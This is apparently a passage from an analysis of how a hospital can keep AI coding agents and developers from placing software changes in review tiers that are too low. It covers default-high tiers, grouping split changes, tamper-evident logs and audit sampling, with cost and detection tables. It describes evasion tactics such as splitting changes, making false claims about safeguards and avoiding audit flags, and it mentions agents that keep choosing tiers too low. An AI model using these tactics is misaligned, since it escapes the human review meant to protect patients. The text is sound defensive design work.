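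Kang's framework, GAIE, doesn't let the agent that wrote the code approve its deployment. The hospital should apply the same principle to the tier, because the tier determines whether a person looks at the change. The agent and the requester couldn't lower a tier, but they could still raise one, since they may know of a danger that others have missed.

Kang lists "classification evasion" as a threat. GAIE's rule for uncertain tasks offers little defence, because a developer who confidently enters a false value shows no uncertainty. GAIE's dependency analysis is a better defence because it examines the code rather than the developer's description of it.

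### Which safeguards would work?

The hospital could put every change in the high tier until someone justifies a lower one, much as software starts in class C under IEC 62304. Leaving a form blank would then no longer reduce review. But an agent can write a convincing justification in seconds, so the hospital should accept only reasons that someone can check, such as a test showing that the agent's credential can't alter the pump software.

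The hospital could also classify each change before giving credit for safeguards, as the FDA does with documentation levels. It would record this first tier, then each reduction separately with the evidence for it. If ward managers stopped reading the rota, the hospital could immediately find every change whose tier depended on their check. Giving no credit for safeguards would prevent developers from lowering a tier with false claims about them, but it would also remove the reward for building real ones.

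Grouping related changes would prevent most splitting. The hospital could classify changes by their combined effect if they come from the same request or alter the same function within 30 days. The eight payment batches would then return to the middle tier. A developer could get around the 30-day limit by waiting longer, so the hospital should also compare the current software with the last fully reviewed version. The rule would also group some unrelated changes and delay them for unnecessary review.

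Someone who gains nothing from a quick release should set the tier. For routine changes, a program could set it by applying fixed rules to the altered files and the agent's permissions, without considering the wording of the request. A pump safety engineer could settle disputes. Yew and colleagues similarly suggest that the EU consider having independent third parties assess risk. But neither an outside assessor nor the engineer is necessarily independent. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies, and an engineer who reports to the head of the software team may be under the same deadline pressure as the developer.

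Having fewer tiers leaves fewer boundaries to argue about, but moving a change across one can save more review time. With three tiers, moving a change from high to middle saves 50 minutes of review, and moving it from middle to low saves ten. With only a high and a low tier, moving it down saves an hour. Merging tiers could also lengthen review for developers who classify their changes honestly. If all twelve daily rota changes joined the high tier, their review would take twelve hours a day instead of two. Merging classes makes most sense when they already require nearly the same work, like classes B and C in IEC 62304.

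All of these safeguards depend on reliable records. Kang recommends storage that allows additions but not edits, with each entry containing a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that any later change can be detected. This stops a developer from improving the original description after an incident, but it doesn't ensure that the description was accurate when it was written.

### What an audit would find and cost

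In an audit, someone takes a sample of past changes and classifies them again from the code, without relying on the original form. If each change has the same chance of selection and the auditor recognises every wrong tier:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share audited)^(number under-classified)

For a 5% audit and 20 under-classified changes, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The hospital makes 30 changes a day outside the high tier, 12 to the rota and 18 to the website, or 900 in 30 days. Suppose 20 of those 900 belong in a higher tier. Auditing one change takes an hour and costs $100. The last column is calculated for auditors who recognise only 60% of the wrong tiers they examine.

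| Share audited | Audits a month | Monthly cost | Chance of finding at least one | The same, if auditors recognise 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | $4,500 | 64% | 46% |
| 10% | 90 | $9,000 | 88% | 71% |
| 14% | 126 | $12,600 | 95% | 83% |
| 20% | 180 | $18,000 | 99% | 92% |

Even a perfect auditor with a 5% sample would find only one of the 20 on average. The hospital should treat one finding as a reason to look for more. It could check other changes with the same requester or the same justification. If every wrong tier relied on the same false claim about a ward manager's check, one finding could lead the hospital to all of them.

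A 5% audit is a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose a developer gets a high-tier change into the low tier and avoids an hour's wait. If the only consequence of being caught is having to wait for that review, the expected delay is 5% of an hour, or three minutes. To offset the benefit, the penalty would have to be 20 times the time saved. The hospital could, for example, send the developer's next 20 low-tier changes to the high tier. It should reserve this penalty for deliberate or repeated misclassification, because people who fear punishment for honest mistakes may stop admitting doubts. An agent loses nothing by waiting, so if it keeps choosing tiers that are too low, the hospital should stop asking it to choose.

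Choosing some of the sample deliberately could make the same 45 audits much more effective. Suppose the hospital flags 90 of the 900 changes because they fall just below a threshold or received credit for a human check. It audits 30 of these and 15 of the other 810. The result depends on where the 20 under-classified changes are:

| Under-classified changes among the 90 flagged | Among the other 810 | Chance of finding at least one |
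|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 99% |
| 2 | 18 | 68% |
| 0 | 20 | 31% |

Good flags raise the chance from 64% to 99% at no extra cost, but it falls to 31% if developers learn to avoid them. The hospital should keep some details secret, change them occasionally, and always leave part of the sample random.

An audit after release also comes too late to prevent harm from the changes it examines. It can't replace simple rules, such as always putting changes to the pump software in the high tier.

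A pump engineer who doesn't work on the website or the rota could do the audits, with a nurse to judge what a fault would mean on the ward. The 45 hours a month are more than a quarter of the engineer's working time. Internal auditors who report to the hospital's board would be more independent but might need technical help. An outside firm would have the least to gain from a quick release. At $250 an hour, the same audits would cost $11,250 a month, so the hospital might hire a firm only once a year to repeat some of the engineer's audits. An agent based on a different developer's model could also screen all 900 changes cheaply and suggest which to flag, but a person should choose the random part of the sample and decide whether a tier was wrong.
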